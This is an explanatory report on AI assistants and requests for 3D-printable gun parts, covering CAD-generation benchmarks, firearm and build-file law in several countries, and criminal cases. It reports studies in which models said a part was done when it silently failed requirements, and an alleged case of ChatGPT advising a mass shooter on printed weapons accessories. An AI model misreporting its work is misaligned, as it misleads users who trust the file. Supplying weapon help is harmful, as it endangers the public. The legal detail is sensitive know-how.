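# How AI assistants should handle requests for 3D-printable gun parts and export-controlled aerospace parts

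## Build files and the AI systems that write them

3D printing, or additive manufacturing, makes solid objects by laying down thin layers of material under computer control. Hobbyists print plastic knobs and brackets at home, while manufacturers use larger machines to print metal parts for aircraft and rockets. Designing such objects used to take training in engineering software. AI assistants, which are chat programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that run on large language models, can now do part of that work. People ask them to design and improve parts and to find out why a print failed. Most of these requests are presumably for ordinary objects, but a few involve gun parts, or aerospace parts whose designs cannot leave the country without government permission.

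The law and a judgement about harm should both guide how an assistant treats those few requests, and both depend on what the assistant provides. Often that is a build file, a digital file from which a 3D printer can make an object, directly or after routine conversion. Several types of file fit this definition, and a harmless part illustrates how they differ.

### From a description to a printed knob

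Suppose the plastic knob that tightens a camera tripod has cracked and its owner wants a new one. The job starts with a description of the knob as a round grip with shallow finger notches and a threaded hole for the tripod's screw. The most important facts at this stage are the size of the screw and how much room the knob has to turn. Only the owner can supply these, and any designer, human or machine, would have to guess without them.

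The CAD (computer-aided design) file comes next, and it holds an editable model of the part. In the parametric models that engineers use, the file stores the modelling steps as well as the finished shape, so a change to the hole's diameter carries through to everything that depends on it. *Towards High-Fidelity CAD Generation via LLM-Driven Program Generation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as an ordered sequence of features. Each feature has an operation type, some numbers such as lengths and angles, and sometimes a reference to particular faces or edges. Software called a geometry kernel applies the features one at a time: Bᵢ = Φ(Bᵢ₋₁, fᵢ), where Bᵢ₋₁ is the solid so far, fᵢ is the next feature and Φ is the kernel's operation. For the knob, the sequence might be to draw a circle, extend it into a cylinder, cut the notches, cut the hole and round off the rim. The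 last step has to refer to the rim, which exists only once the earlier steps have run. Whoever does the modelling supplies the dimensions, the order of steps and the choice of edges.

The designer then exports a surface mesh, a skin of small flat triangles that approximates the shape. A mesh prints well but is awkward to edit. STL, the traditional mesh format, keeps none of the modelling steps and does not record whether its numbers are in millimetres or inches, so the user has to know the scale. Engineers who want to exchange an exact shape use formats such as STEP, which describe the curved surfaces themselves and how they join.

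Slicing software cuts the mesh into layers, plans the print head's path and writes machine instructions, usually in G-code. The user chooses the material, the part's orientation and whether it needs temporary supports. Because the instructions suit a particular printer and material, a G-code file is harder to reuse on other setups than a mesh. The user then loads the printer, watches for trouble, cleans up the part and screws it on. Everything after the CAD model is ordinary work for someone who owns a printer, so CAD files and meshes count as build files alongside G-code.

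### Three ways AI enters

A language model can write a CAD model as a program. With CadQuery, a Python library, a few lines of code define a solid, and running them produces the shape. Because the program is text, a chat reply can contain a complete build file without an attachment. Earlier systems had trouble selecting edges, because the edges do not appear in the program. Li and colleagues solve this by having the language model describe the edges it needs in plain words, which a second neural network matches to the current solid. They trained the system on more than 140,000 real designs. *TOOLCAD* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model call modelling tools one operation at a time and read the CAD engine's response after each. In its tests, GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, completed about 63% of the parts, most of them simple. An open model small enough to run on a good desktop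 computer completed 28% before special training and 62% after it.

AI can also turn an image into a 3D shape. Some systems output a mesh, which captures the look of an object, while others rebuild an editable CAD model from a drawing or rendered views. The usual measure of success is intersection over union, the volume shared by the generated and correct shapes divided by the total volume they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. *CADMAGEDDON* (2026) lists scores of up to 0.963 on sets of 1,000 parts for leading general-purpose models that receive images and can run Python code. But a part can score high and still be useless, as a knob would if its hole had no thread but the rest of its shape was correct. *BenchCAD* (May 2026) describes this pattern, with outlines roughly right but threads and rounded edges missing.

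The third route is an agent, a language model that works in a loop, taking an action, checking the result and choosing the next action. Some agents operate CAD software through the screen with mouse and keyboard, while others write scripts for it. The three routes overlap, since a current agent may read a drawing, write code and inspect the result within one job.

### How well the systems work

*Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) is the most useful of the late-2026 tests for ordinary parts. It tested 13 AI systems on 30 parts to model from a written description, 30 to model and then modify, and 40 to rebuild from an engineering drawing, all in the free CAD program FreeCAD. On 24 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, running in the company's coding tool Claude Code, had the highest mean score, 61.03%, which is not the share of parts it finished correctly. Only 15 of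 the 100 tasks had a perfect score from any system, and 393 of the 1,300 attempts scored zero. Scores were highest on drawings, where Opus 5.5 averaged 84.66%. The highest averages on the other tasks were 55.48% for written descriptions and 44.37% for modelling followed by modification. Running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on all 100 tasks cost about $318 and took under 15 minutes a part on average.

The scoring is strict. Each part receives a geometry score g and a specification score s, both between 0 and 1, and the total is 2gs/(g + s), which stays low if either is low. On one connector, Claude Fable 5.1 got every stated dimension right (s = 1), but its shape differed enough from the reference that g was 0.265 and the total was 0.42. On a plate with 86 stated parameters, the same model scored 0.999, while nine of the 13 systems scored zero. Chen and colleagues also give zero to any CAD model that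 lacks an editable feature history, whatever its shape. Engineers have good reason to want that history, but printing does not require it, so the scores probably understate how often these systems could produce something printable. The scores also do not measure whether the printed part would survive use.

Mechanisms are harder to design than single parts because their pieces have to work together. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) set 46 design tasks, such as clamps, counters and alarm clocks, and tested the results in a physics simulation. GPT-6 Astra produced one working design when it had only the requirements, eight when it also had a simulator, and 22 when a testing system reported which functions had failed and by how much. Between them, four models solved 34 of the tasks. Feedback also helped Fable 5.1 fix a gripper that had picked up an object once but tipped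 it over on release, so that the second grasp closed on nothing. After the model was given the measured forces, it widened the contact pads, and both grasps succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also printed and assembled several of the designs, including a two-digit counter and a timer.

Agents restricted to the screen have done much worse. *CADWorld* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 200 FreeCAD tasks. The best agent completed 17.5% of them, compared with 87% for a human expert, and no agent completed any of the tasks on toolpaths for cutting machines. The 17.5% is likely out of date, because the best agent ran on GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's launch page for a later model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a new standard in operating computers and browsers.

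An error in a part does the least damage when it is obvious. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) examined silent errors, where the AI reports that the job is done and the part is a valid solid that renders properly but fails at least one requirement. Four models each attempted 13 small tasks three times, and a geometry kernel measured the results. When the models wrote the code in one go, they reported completion in 153 of 156 attempts, and 22 of the 156 parts (14.1%) were silently wrong. One was a plate whose four holes stopped partway through. Halving or doubling the tolerances changed few or none of the verdicts, so these were not borderline cases.

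Rodrigues and colleagues stopped accepting "done" until the model had seen measurements of its final shape, and silent failures fell to 5 of 156, or 3.2%. The models received only the measurements, not the verdict. A comparison run with the same feedback but the old rule about when a model could report completion produced 14 silent failures. This suggests that the new rule accounted for much of the improvement, although the difference is statistically marginal on those counts alone. Thirteen tasks are too few to apply the percentages to other parts, and the models were not the strongest of late 2026. One task, an L-shaped bracket, had an ambiguous specification, but the gap remains without it, with rates of 11.1% before the change and 1.4% after.

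### Why a build file differs from an explanation

Someone who reads an explanation of how to make a tripod knob still has to understand it, choose dimensions and carry out the steps. A build file already contains most of the design choices, and a machine can use it to produce the part for any number of people who could not have made those choices themselves.

Such a user is also badly placed to notice a mistake. A machinist working from a drawing may see that a hole is too short. When the model goes straight to the machine, it is also the specification, as Rodrigues and colleagues point out, so an inspector who checks the part against it will approve the error. A build file written by an assistant lowers the skill that a task demands, but users may trust the file more than they should.

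The line between an explanation and a build file is not sharp. An explanation that gives every dimension and every modelling step in order is already close to a CAD program, and AI keeps making it easier to turn one into the other. If systems can rebuild parts from engineering drawings with an average score near 85%, then turning a good drawing into a build file is becoming routine. An assistant that judged its output by file type alone would miss explanations and drawings that are close to being build files.

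### Four kinds of request

Most benchmarks imitate requests to design a part from a description. These requests require the most work from the assistant because it has to supply the shape itself. The description usually gives some idea of what the part is for.

Optimising a supplied part is different, because the user already has a design and wants it lighter, stronger or easier to print. *AgentsCAD* (2026) describes a system for making parts easier to print, in which one agent proposes changes to a CAD model and another checks them, repeating until the design is good enough to test on a printer. *Task-Driven 3D Printability Assistance via Geometry- and Knowledge-Grounded LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers advice on an uploaded STL file. *CADEngBench* (2026) reports that AI models still struggle with edits that must preserve a part's function. But even a modest improvement may make a failing design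 work.

File conversions vary in difficulty. Slicing a mesh into G-code takes a few clicks, but recovering an editable CAD model from a mesh means reconstructing steps that the file no longer contains. Some systems handle every step from a plain-language idea to printer-ready G-code; *Kinematics-Grounded Agentic AI for Robotic Additive Manufacturing Process Planning* (2026) cites demonstrations of this. A user who asks only for a conversion may say nothing about the object, which leaves the assistant with little information besides the geometry.

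Diagnosing a failed print often involves no design work. The user sends a photograph of a warped part or a stretch of G-code and asks what went wrong. *LLM-ADAM* (2026) proposes to catch faults before printing by checking the G-code in separate stages. An earlier system, LLM-3D Print, inspects images during printing and can correct the process. The advice is usually the same whatever the object is, and the assistant may never see the whole object. But for someone who already has a file, a failed print may be the only remaining obstacle to making the part.

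### Two meanings of dual use

People who write about AI safety call something dual use if it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses the term in this broad sense for biology and cybersecurity, where the company blocks certain tasks. In export law the term is narrower and covers items with both civil and military uses. A lock pick is dual use only in the broad sense, since locksmiths and burglars both want one but it has little or no military use. A heat-resistant bearing may be dual use in the narrow sense even though it is useless for burglary.

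The worry with gun parts is that someone who could not lawfully buy a weapon, or who wants an untraceable one, will print the part at home and commit violence. That harm requires a physical object, and a file that works without expertise is dangerous because it lets untrained people make one. With aerospace parts, the worry is that a foreign state will gain military capability. Its engineers and factories can make the part once they know how, so the harm may occur when they receive the design, before anyone prints anything and even if the sender had no bad intent. Ease of use therefore matters little, because an unfinished model or a detailed written answer that is useless to a hobbyist with a printer may give a competent engineer the only information they lacked.

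## When a printable part is legally a firearm component

US federal law regulates only a few of a rifle's dozens of parts. An adult can order a barrel, trigger or sight by mail without a background check, although some states are stricter. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun law, says it does not control gun parts except frames, receivers and certain parts of silencers and machine guns. A request for "a gun part" may therefore be for an ordinary piece of plastic or for something that is legally a complete firearm.

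### The parts that federal law regulates

The main federal statute is the Gun Control Act of 1968. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, a firearm is a weapon that uses an explosive to fire a projectile, and the term also covers a weapon that is designed to do this or "may readily be converted" to do it. The frame or receiver of such a weapon and a silencer are also firearms. Guns made in or before 1898 and some replicas of them are exempt as antiques.

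The law treats the frame or receiver as the gun itself because nearly every other part is replaceable. A licensed manufacturer marks it with the serial number, and a dealer who sells one on its own must run a background check on the buyer. Someone who prints one at home gets the regulated part without going through a dealer, which is why much of the argument over printed guns concerns this part.

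ATF's *Definition of Frame or Receiver* identifies a frame or receiver by what it holds. In a handgun, the frame is the part that houses the sear, a catch that holds back the hammer or striker until the shooter pulls the trigger. In a rifle or shotgun, the receiver is the part that houses the bolt or whatever else closes the rear of the barrel. AR-15-type rifles are an exception that would be impossible to guess from the part's shape. Their bolt sits in the upper half, but the rule keeps ATF's longstanding classification of the lower half as the receiver. In many pistols the grip is the frame, while in others the frame is a removable chassis inside the grip, so two printed grips can look much alike even though only one is legally a gun.

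A conversion device turns a semi-automatic gun, which fires one shot per trigger pull, into an automatic one. The U.S. Code (2010) defines a machine gun to include any part "designed and intended solely and exclusively" for that purpose, so the device is itself a machine gun even if its owner has no gun to attach it to. The definition also includes sets of parts designed and intended for a conversion. Private individuals may possess only machine guns that were already lawfully in circulation in May 1986, which rules out newly printed devices.

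For silencers, the definition covers more small parts. It includes any device that muffles a portable firearm, any set of parts designed and intended for building such a device, and "any part intended only for use" in building one. A single internal piece can therefore be a firearm. The National Firearms Act of 1934 also requires owners to register silencers, but that duty lapsed for some people in August 2026. OPB's *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Texas, James Wesley Hendrix, invalidated key parts of the Act in more than a dozen states. The Northern District of Texas opinion in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives* starts from Congress's power to tax, which was the basis for the 1934 Act. Congress has since cut the tax on silencers to zero. The injunction took effect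 on 13 August but does not cover everyone, according to John Pierce Esq.'s *Texas NFA Injunction Is Now in Effect*. CBS News's *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits* (2026) cites sources who said in September that the president had ordered the Justice Department not to appeal. The ruling concerns the 1934 Act, so a silencer remains a firearm under the Gun Control Act.

The Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988 applies to whole guns. It bans a gun that a standard walk-through metal detector would miss, or one with a major component that would not show its true shape on an airport X-ray machine. Congress most recently extended the Act until 2031. A frame or receiver on its own does not count as a gun under the Act. Whether the finished gun breaks the law depends on its materials and its other parts, which a build file for one part usually does not determine.

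Federal gun law does not regulate most other objects. A sight mount, a toy blaster and a film prop are not firearms, unless someone could readily turn them into one. Some accessories change the legal class of the gun they are fitted to. A shoulder stock is unregulated on its own, but fitting it to a pistol can create a short-barrelled rifle, which the 1934 Act covers. In May 2026 ATF (2026) proposed definitions of "component", "part" and "accessories and attachments". These would apply to its rules under the Arms Export Control Act but would not change what counts as a firearm under the 1968 statute.

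### Unfinished frames and the courts

A block of metal becomes a frame gradually. For years, companies sold nearly finished frames, often in kits with the rest of the pistol, and treated them as unregulated. Buyers went through no background check, and the finished guns had no serial numbers. Federal law does not require a serial number on a gun made for personal use, as ATF acknowledged when it issued a new rule in 2022. Police struggle to trace guns without serial numbers, which is why they are called "ghost guns".

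Under the 2022 rule, a frame or receiver includes an unfinished one that is designed to be completed into a working frame or receiver, or that can "readily" be completed into one. Raw material does not count, and neither does a casting or "printing" that is not yet "clearly identifiable as an unfinished component part of a weapon". ATF weighs eight factors to decide whether a part can readily be completed, including time, expertise, equipment and expense. It may also consider any jigs, tools or instructions that the seller provides. A blank that is unregulated when sold alone can therefore be a firearm when the seller includes a template.

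Manufacturers and gun owners challenged ATF's rule on gun kits and incomplete frames, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court ruled against them 7 to 2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The Court held that the rule did not contradict the Gun Control Act on its face, but it did not decide whether ATF could apply the rule to every product. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned for the majority that words for man-made things often cover unfinished ones, as when people call an unfinished manuscript a novel or an unassembled flat-pack a table. He concluded that at least some kits are weapons and at least some incomplete frames are frames. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that Congress put the words about ready conversion in the clause on weapons but not in the clause on frames. The Court did not draw a line for harder cases or address whether the rule was constitutional.

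That question went back to a trial court in Texas. In *Defense Distributed v. Blanche*, Chief Judge Reed O'Connor ruled on 17 August 2026 that the provisions on unfinished frames and kits were unconstitutional, and he entered final judgment the next day (CAT Outdoors, *The Ghost Gun Rule Survived the Supreme Court*, 2026). Defense Distributed is a Texas company that sells unfinished frames and publishes gun files. Its co-plaintiff, the Second Amendment Foundation, is a gun-rights membership group.

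*Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era 'Ghost Gun' Rule Unconstitutional*, by Josh C, sets out O'Connor's two reasons. The first was that the rule is vague, which violates the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. O'Connor wrote that eight factors without fixed weights leave people with "guesswork and intuition" about when an object becomes a firearm. The other was that the rule violates the Second Amendment, which requires the government to show that a gun law fits the country's historical tradition. The government cited colonial rules on testing barrels and storing gunpowder. O'Connor replied that those rules were mainly meant to prevent accidents, whereas the 2022 rule was meant to make home-made guns traceable. He wrote that the rule "contradicts the actual historical tradition of personal gunsmithing", as quoted in *SCOTUS Statutory Ruling Not the Final Word on Biden-Era "Frame or Receiver"*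 (2026) by NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association. He sided with the government on three claims about administrative procedure.

The judgment, whose scope some headlines greatly overstated, stops federal officials from enforcing the provisions only against the company, the Foundation and the Foundation's current and future members, and only for four named Defense Distributed products. The rule still applies to everyone else. Schwaar (2026) points out in *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means for New York's 3D Printer Gun* that the judgment doesn't affect state laws either. A higher court could still reverse the decision. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ silence in major gun cases tests Second Amendment advocates' trust* (2026) reported on 23 August that the administration was considering an appeal, so anyone who wants to rely on the judgment should check the docket first.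 ATF was also reviewing the rule in May 2026 and had not proposed any change.

The ruling matters less for 3D printing than for kits, because a home printer usually makes a finished receiver, which is a firearm under the statute itself. O'Connor left that statute in place. A user who tells an assistant that a judge has legalised printed receivers has misread a decision about unfinished ones. The Second Amendment reasoning could extend to finished receivers if higher courts adopted it, because it rests on a tradition of making guns at home, whether or not the part is finished.

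AI assistants may also affect which unfinished parts count as "readily" completable. In one of ATF's examples of a regulated blank, the buyer has "online instructions and common hand tools". If assistants reduce the skill needed to finish a part, then in principle more unfinished parts become firearms under the law, even though the parts themselves haven't changed. No court appears to have considered this.

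### Making a gun, having a file and sharing one

The law treats making a gun for personal use, possessing a build file and sharing that file as separate acts, and a place may permit one of them and punish another. US federal law lets people make a gun for personal use without a licence, provided that the gun is not of a prohibited kind and they are not barred from having guns, as most people with felony convictions are. There is no general federal ban on having a build file for a gun or sharing one within the country, although export rules can apply when the file goes abroad or reaches a foreign person.

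New Jersey is far stricter. Its 2018 statute, reproduced in Judge Cheryl Krause's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), makes it a crime to print a firearm, receiver, magazine or firearm component without a manufacturer's registration or licence. It is also a crime to distribute certain files "by any means, including the Internet" to a person in New Jersey who has no such licence. This covers "computer-aided design files or other code or instructions" that are "stored and displayed in electronic format as a digital model" and "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make any of the listed items. A 2022 amendment raised the offence from third to second degree, according to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. A constitutional challenge failed in a federal appeals court in February 2026,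 and in late November the state opposed the challengers' petition to the Supreme Court in *No. 26-184* (2026).

The words "may be used" describe what a file can do, and the clause does not mention the sender's or recipient's intent. It covers CAD files by name, and "other code" seems broad enough to include a CAD program that an assistant writes in a chat reply. The statute less clearly covers a prose explanation, which is not a "digital model". Its list of items is wider than the federal one because it includes magazines and any "firearm component". The clause appears to be untested for companies whose assistants generate files on request. Defense Distributed deals with the problem by screening its customers, turning away everyone outside the United States and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. General-purpose chat assistants seldom have a comparable check.

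Other places draw the lines differently.

| Place | Printing a gun or regulated part at home | Build files for guns |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Lawful for personal use if the maker may own guns; conversion devices are off limits, and silencers generally need registration first | No general ban within the country; export rules can apply |
| New Jersey | A crime without a manufacturer's licence | A crime to distribute to an unlicensed person in the state |
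| California | A crime without a manufacturer's licence | Distributors may face civil suits for supplying unlicensed people in the state |
| European Union | Unlawful without authorisation from the member state | The firearms directive contains no offence; national laws vary |
| United Kingdom | Unlawful without the relevant certificate or authority | Terrorism law can apply; a wider ban was still only a proposal in 2023 |
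| Canada | Unlawful without authorisation | A crime to possess for the purpose of making or trafficking guns, or to distribute knowing of that purpose |
| New South Wales | Unlawful without a licence or permit | A crime to possess without authority |

In 2021, Delaware adopted a file clause much like New Jersey's, while Texas has no comparable law. New York has gone further and will require 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts. California's attorney general and San Francisco's city attorney sued an online library of gun files in February 2026 (Sharp, 2026, *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company*).

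Lists of regulated parts are longer outside the United States. The EU's 2021 firearms directive covers "essential components", which include barrels, slides and bolts as well as frames and receivers. British law has a similar list, and Canada added barrels and handgun slides to its controls in 2023. A barrel that an American can buy by post is controlled in London or Paris. An assistant that applied the US federal definition everywhere would wrongly treat many of these parts as ordinary hardware.

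Laws on files differ most in what they require the state to prove. Canada's 2023 offence depends on purpose, so it treats a researcher who keeps a file to study it differently from someone about to print it. New South Wales criminalised possession itself in 2015, with a maximum sentence of 14 years and exceptions for authorised people. Its definition of possession includes controlling a file on someone else's computer, which could cover a file saved in an online chat account. British prosecutors have charged people who kept gun-making instructions with a terrorism offence that covers information useful to an attacker. A 2023 government bill would have created a broader offence for printable gun templates, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. Legislatures keep revisiting this subject, so an assistant should look up the current law before telling a user in any of these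 places that a file is lawful.

### A supplier in court

A company may face legal trouble without making a gun or sharing a file. On 5 October 2026 San Diego County, with help from the gun-control group Giffords Law Center, sued Polymaker, which makes plastic filament for 3D printers. The county relies on California's laws against unfair competition and false advertising. In the complaint, quoted in *San Diego County Sues Filament Maker Over Its 2A Ties* (Edwards, 2026), the county concedes that filament "is not inherently illicit" and does not seek to ban its sale. It alleges that Polymaker developed gun-themed products, sponsored influencers who print guns and gave technical advice on using its filament for firearms. Sharp wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* that Polymaker did not respond to requests for comment.

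Part of the case relies on the California term "firearm precursor part", which covers an unfinished article "marketed or sold to the public to become or be used" as a working frame or receiver once completed. California's justice department has put a solid block of aluminium in this category because of how its seller marketed it, although a plain block is raw material under the federal rule. Edwards, who writes for a gun-rights outlet, calls the definition ridiculously broad and objects that the county is suing Polymaker over what it said about a lawful product and to whom. He adds that the complaint alleges no marketing aimed specifically at California.

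The county's claims are unproven, and false-advertising law applies less clearly to an AI company that sells no filament. But the acts the county complains of include giving technical advice, which is most of what an assistant provides. If the suit succeeds, a supplier of a general-purpose product could be liable for helping customers use it to make guns.

### Four borderline parts

A solid film prop with no working parts is not a firearm under US federal law, however real it looks. A "prop" with an interior that could house a working sear may be one, because the definition depends on what the part can hold, whatever the user calls it. In Britain, making even a solid replica can be an offence. The Violent Crime Reduction Act 2006 prohibits making realistic imitation firearms, with defences for films, theatre, museums and historical re-enactment.

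A sight mount doesn't hold a sear or bolt and plays no part in firing a gun, so it is an unregulated accessory under federal law. It is not an essential component in the EU either. In New Jersey, someone could argue that a mount is a "firearm component", but that would be a strained reading because a gun works without one.

How the law treats an unfinished frame can depend on facts other than its shape. The same blank may be unregulated on its own but a firearm when it comes with a jig. It may also be protected from federal enforcement if it is one of the four Defense Distributed products and its owner belongs to the Second Amendment Foundation. State law may forbid it in all three situations. A half-printed receiver raises a different issue for an assistant, because the build file describes the whole part even if the printer stopped midway.

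A spring that fits both a rifle and a staple gun is unregulated under federal law. The words "solely and exclusively" keep a single shared part out of the machine-gun definition, and "intended only" does the same for silencers. A set of parts can still be covered if someone assembles it for a conversion, even if each part has another use. New Jersey's clause isn't limited to parts with only one use. Read literally, it could cover a file for the spring, because a person may use that file to print a gun component, although a court might well read it more narrowly.

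### "It is legal where I live"

Users who want help with a gun part may say that it is legal where they live. An assistant can seldom confirm their location, and even a correct address would not establish their age, criminal record or licences. Users are also usually talking about the legality of making the part, while supplying the build file is a separate act by the company that runs the assistant. As in the New Jersey example, sending the file may be illegal even when the sender is in a state that allows it.

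Sometimes the assistant can tell that a user is wrong to claim that printing a part is legal for them. A private individual in the United States cannot lawfully print a conversion device in any state, so the assistant should give the claim no weight for that part. For a finished receiver in Texas, the claim may well be true of an adult who can lawfully own guns. It is then weak evidence that the user has thought about the rules, since anyone can type it, including someone planning violence.

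Whether a request is lawful does not necessarily show whether it is dangerous. A teenager in Manchester who prints a convincing replica gun for a costume may be committing an offence without being a threat. A person in Texas who may lawfully own guns can print a working one and then use it to kill someone.

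## Printed-gun cases and what an assistant adds

People have killed with guns they partly printed at home, although few cases are well documented. The details of these cases matter for AI assistants because such details can show where the maker found the design and what still went wrong once he had it.

### Six criminal cases

Luigi Mangione shot Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in Manhattan on 4 December 2024. He admitted this on 14 August 2026, when he pleaded guilty in federal court to two counts of stalking resulting in death. According to Associated Press' *Mangione pleads guilty in case of CEO killing* (2026), he also said he had made a gun with the help of a 3D printer. Investigators had said the pistol's frame and silencer were printed. Wired reported soon after the arrest that hobbyists recognised the frame as a freely shared design, but no court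 has ruled on where he got it.

The federal court dismissed the murder and firearms charges against Mangione before his plea, so his conviction covers only stalking. Miller (2026), in *Luigi Mangione returns to court this month*, reports that the judge will sentence him on 18 December. The maximum sentence is life, and the guideline range is roughly 24 to 30 years. On 10 December a state judge will hear his lawyers' argument that New York's double-jeopardy law bars the separate state prosecution, which includes murder and weapons charges. Until a court tries the weapons charges, the account of how he made the gun rests on his own admission and on what investigators have said.

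On Yom Kippur in October 2019, Stephan Balliet tried to shoot his way into a synagogue in Halle, in eastern Germany. He failed to get through the door, then killed a passer-by and a man in a nearby kebab shop. He had built several guns himself, partly from designs that others had published, and some combined printed and metal parts. He had written that he wanted to prove home-made weapons worked. His livestream showed the guns jamming repeatedly, which probably saved lives, though the printed parts were not necessarily to blame. A court sentenced him to life in prison in December 2020.

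Nobody was shot in the cases that led to the early convictions in Japan and Britain. Japanese police arrested Yoshitomo Imura, a technical university employee, in May 2014 after finding five plastic guns at his home, two of which they said could fire lethal rounds. Press reports said he had downloaded design data from foreign websites, and he had shown off a gun of his own design in an online video. A Yokohama court sentenced him to two years in prison. London police found printed gun components in 2017 while searching student Tendai Muswere's flat for drugs. He said they were for a film project, but his browsing history included videos on printing guns that fire live ammunition. He pleaded guilty in 2019 and received three years in prison. The Metropolitan Police believed it was the first British conviction of its kind.

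In a West Virginia case, Timothy Watson sold hundreds of printed conversion devices in 2020 through a website that passed them off as household goods. According to the FBI, one customer was Steven Carrillo, who later shot and killed a federal security officer in Oakland, California. The purchase does not prove that Carrillo used the device in the killing. Watson pleaded guilty to a federal firearms charge in 2021. The charges concerned making and selling the devices, so where the design came from was not at issue.

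The most recent of the six cases involved no attack and ended in a conviction. CBS News' *Baltimore man convicted on weapons charges* reported in December 2026 that investigators had found the man with more than a dozen printed guns. Other harms are less well documented. *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), a New York Law Journal opinion piece from the gun-control group Everytown, lists armed robberies, accidental killings, self-inflicted injuries and makers as young as 14, but gives no figures.

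Imura, Muswere, Balliet and Watson all made their weapons before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their cases show that people could print working gun parts without an AI assistant. Balliet, the Halle attacker, had published designs and plenty of time, but his guns were still unreliable.

### What the recovery counts cover

The United States appears to have no official national count of recovered printed guns. People most often quote ATF's count of "privately made firearms", its term for ghost guns. According to ATF's national trafficking assessment of January 2025, police recovered 27,490 suspected ghost guns in 2023 and sent them in for tracing, up from 1,629 in 2017. The total includes printed guns, guns from kits and guns made from unfinished metal frames, so it is a poor measure of printing.

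The best separate figures come from local police. Everytown collected them from 20 cities and found that recoveries of printed guns rose from about 30 in 2020 to more than 300 in 2024. The rise is steep, but the numbers are small next to ATF's, even allowing for the places not covered. Everytown is an advocacy group, but the counts are the police departments' own.

ATF reported 5,816 recoveries of conversion devices in 2023, compared with 658 in 2019. That count combines printed devices with metal ones, many of them imported. A police force that has recently trained its officers to recognise these small parts will also report more of them, even if the number in circulation has not changed.

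These figures do not count shootings. Police may find a printed gun in a drug search, as they did in London, and they do not send every gun they recover for tracing. Guns that nobody finds are missing from the data. The records also do not show where the maker got the build file or whether anyone helped with it. ATF's count was already climbing quickly before 2022, which anyone who blames AI for the rise would have to explain.

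### Has a chatbot helped with a printed weapon?

No court appears to have found that a chatbot helped someone make a printed weapon part. The most serious allegation concerns the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself.

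According to a media investigation described by Joveski (2026) in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, ChatGPT advised the shooter on assembling and using printed weapons accessories in the months before the attack. Armed with Reason (2026), in *GVPanorama*, a newsletter on gun violence, attributes the investigation to the magazine Mother Jones and goes further, saying the advice helped her build the guns themselves. The difference matters because many accessories are not regulated parts. When Mother Jones published an earlier account of the chats in September, The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) noted that the magazine did not disclose its sources. It may have good reasons to protect them, but outsiders then cannot check the transcripts.

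It is also unclear whether any printed part played a role in the deaths. According to authorities cited by Michigan Public (2026), she carried a long gun and a modified handgun into the school. A news story on the law firm Edelson's website says she took two guns from her home. Neither account establishes that either gun had a printed part.

OpenAI has confirmed part of the background. As Mother Jones (2026) recounts, the company's automated review flagged the account in June 2025 because the user was describing scenarios of gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police, but company leaders decided that the risk did not meet their threshold of "credible and imminent", and OpenAI banned the account. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April 2026, and survivors later filed 30 more, arguing that the company should have gone to the police. A trial could bring the chats into evidence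 and settle what help, if any, ChatGPT gave with printed parts. Researchers have also posed as people planning attacks to see how chatbots respond, but these tests measure what a chatbot will provide, not what a real attacker did with it.

In October 2026 Cody Wilson, the founder of Defense Distributed, presented an AI built specifically to design guns, along with a printed gun he says he made by talking to the AI in ordinary language. Landymore (2026), writing in Futurism, reports that the company trained the system on an online library of millions of digital guns and gun parts, and that the gun apparently fires real ammunition. Hawking (2026), in *Notorious 3D-Printed Gun Activist Debuts 'AI That Can Generate Guns'*, relays a firearms historian's doubts about the design, which includes a feature that the AI seems to have started and never finished. The case shows that AI can take part in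 designing a printed gun, but Wilson has worked on printed guns for 13 years, so his success is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with the same system.

### What uplift means

Uplift is how much more able a person is to do harm with an assistant than they would be without it. If someone who wants to make a working gun part has a chance p₁ of succeeding with the assistant and p₀ without it, the uplift is p₁ − p₀. The baseline, p₀, has to reflect what the person would do without the assistant, which might be to search the web, ask on a forum, try another AI system or give up.

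The same answer can therefore help some people much more than others. A skilled machinist might succeed nine times in ten without help, which leaves little room for improvement. Someone with no printer, no tools and no patience will probably fail even with excellent advice. The people who gain most are probably in between, such as a user who has a printer and a downloaded file but cannot get the part to work.

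Biosecurity researchers have measured uplift by comparing the performance of novices given an AI assistant and the internet with that of novices given only the internet. No one appears to have published such a trial for printed guns. Researchers could run one safely using a harmless mechanism of similar difficulty. Without one, estimates of uplift for gun parts have to be inferred from the cases and from tests on ordinary parts.

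### The argument from availability

People who think that assistants should not refuse often argue from what is already online:

1. Build files for guns are public.
2. A determined person can find them.
3. So an assistant adds nothing to what such a person can do.
4. So refusing is pointless.

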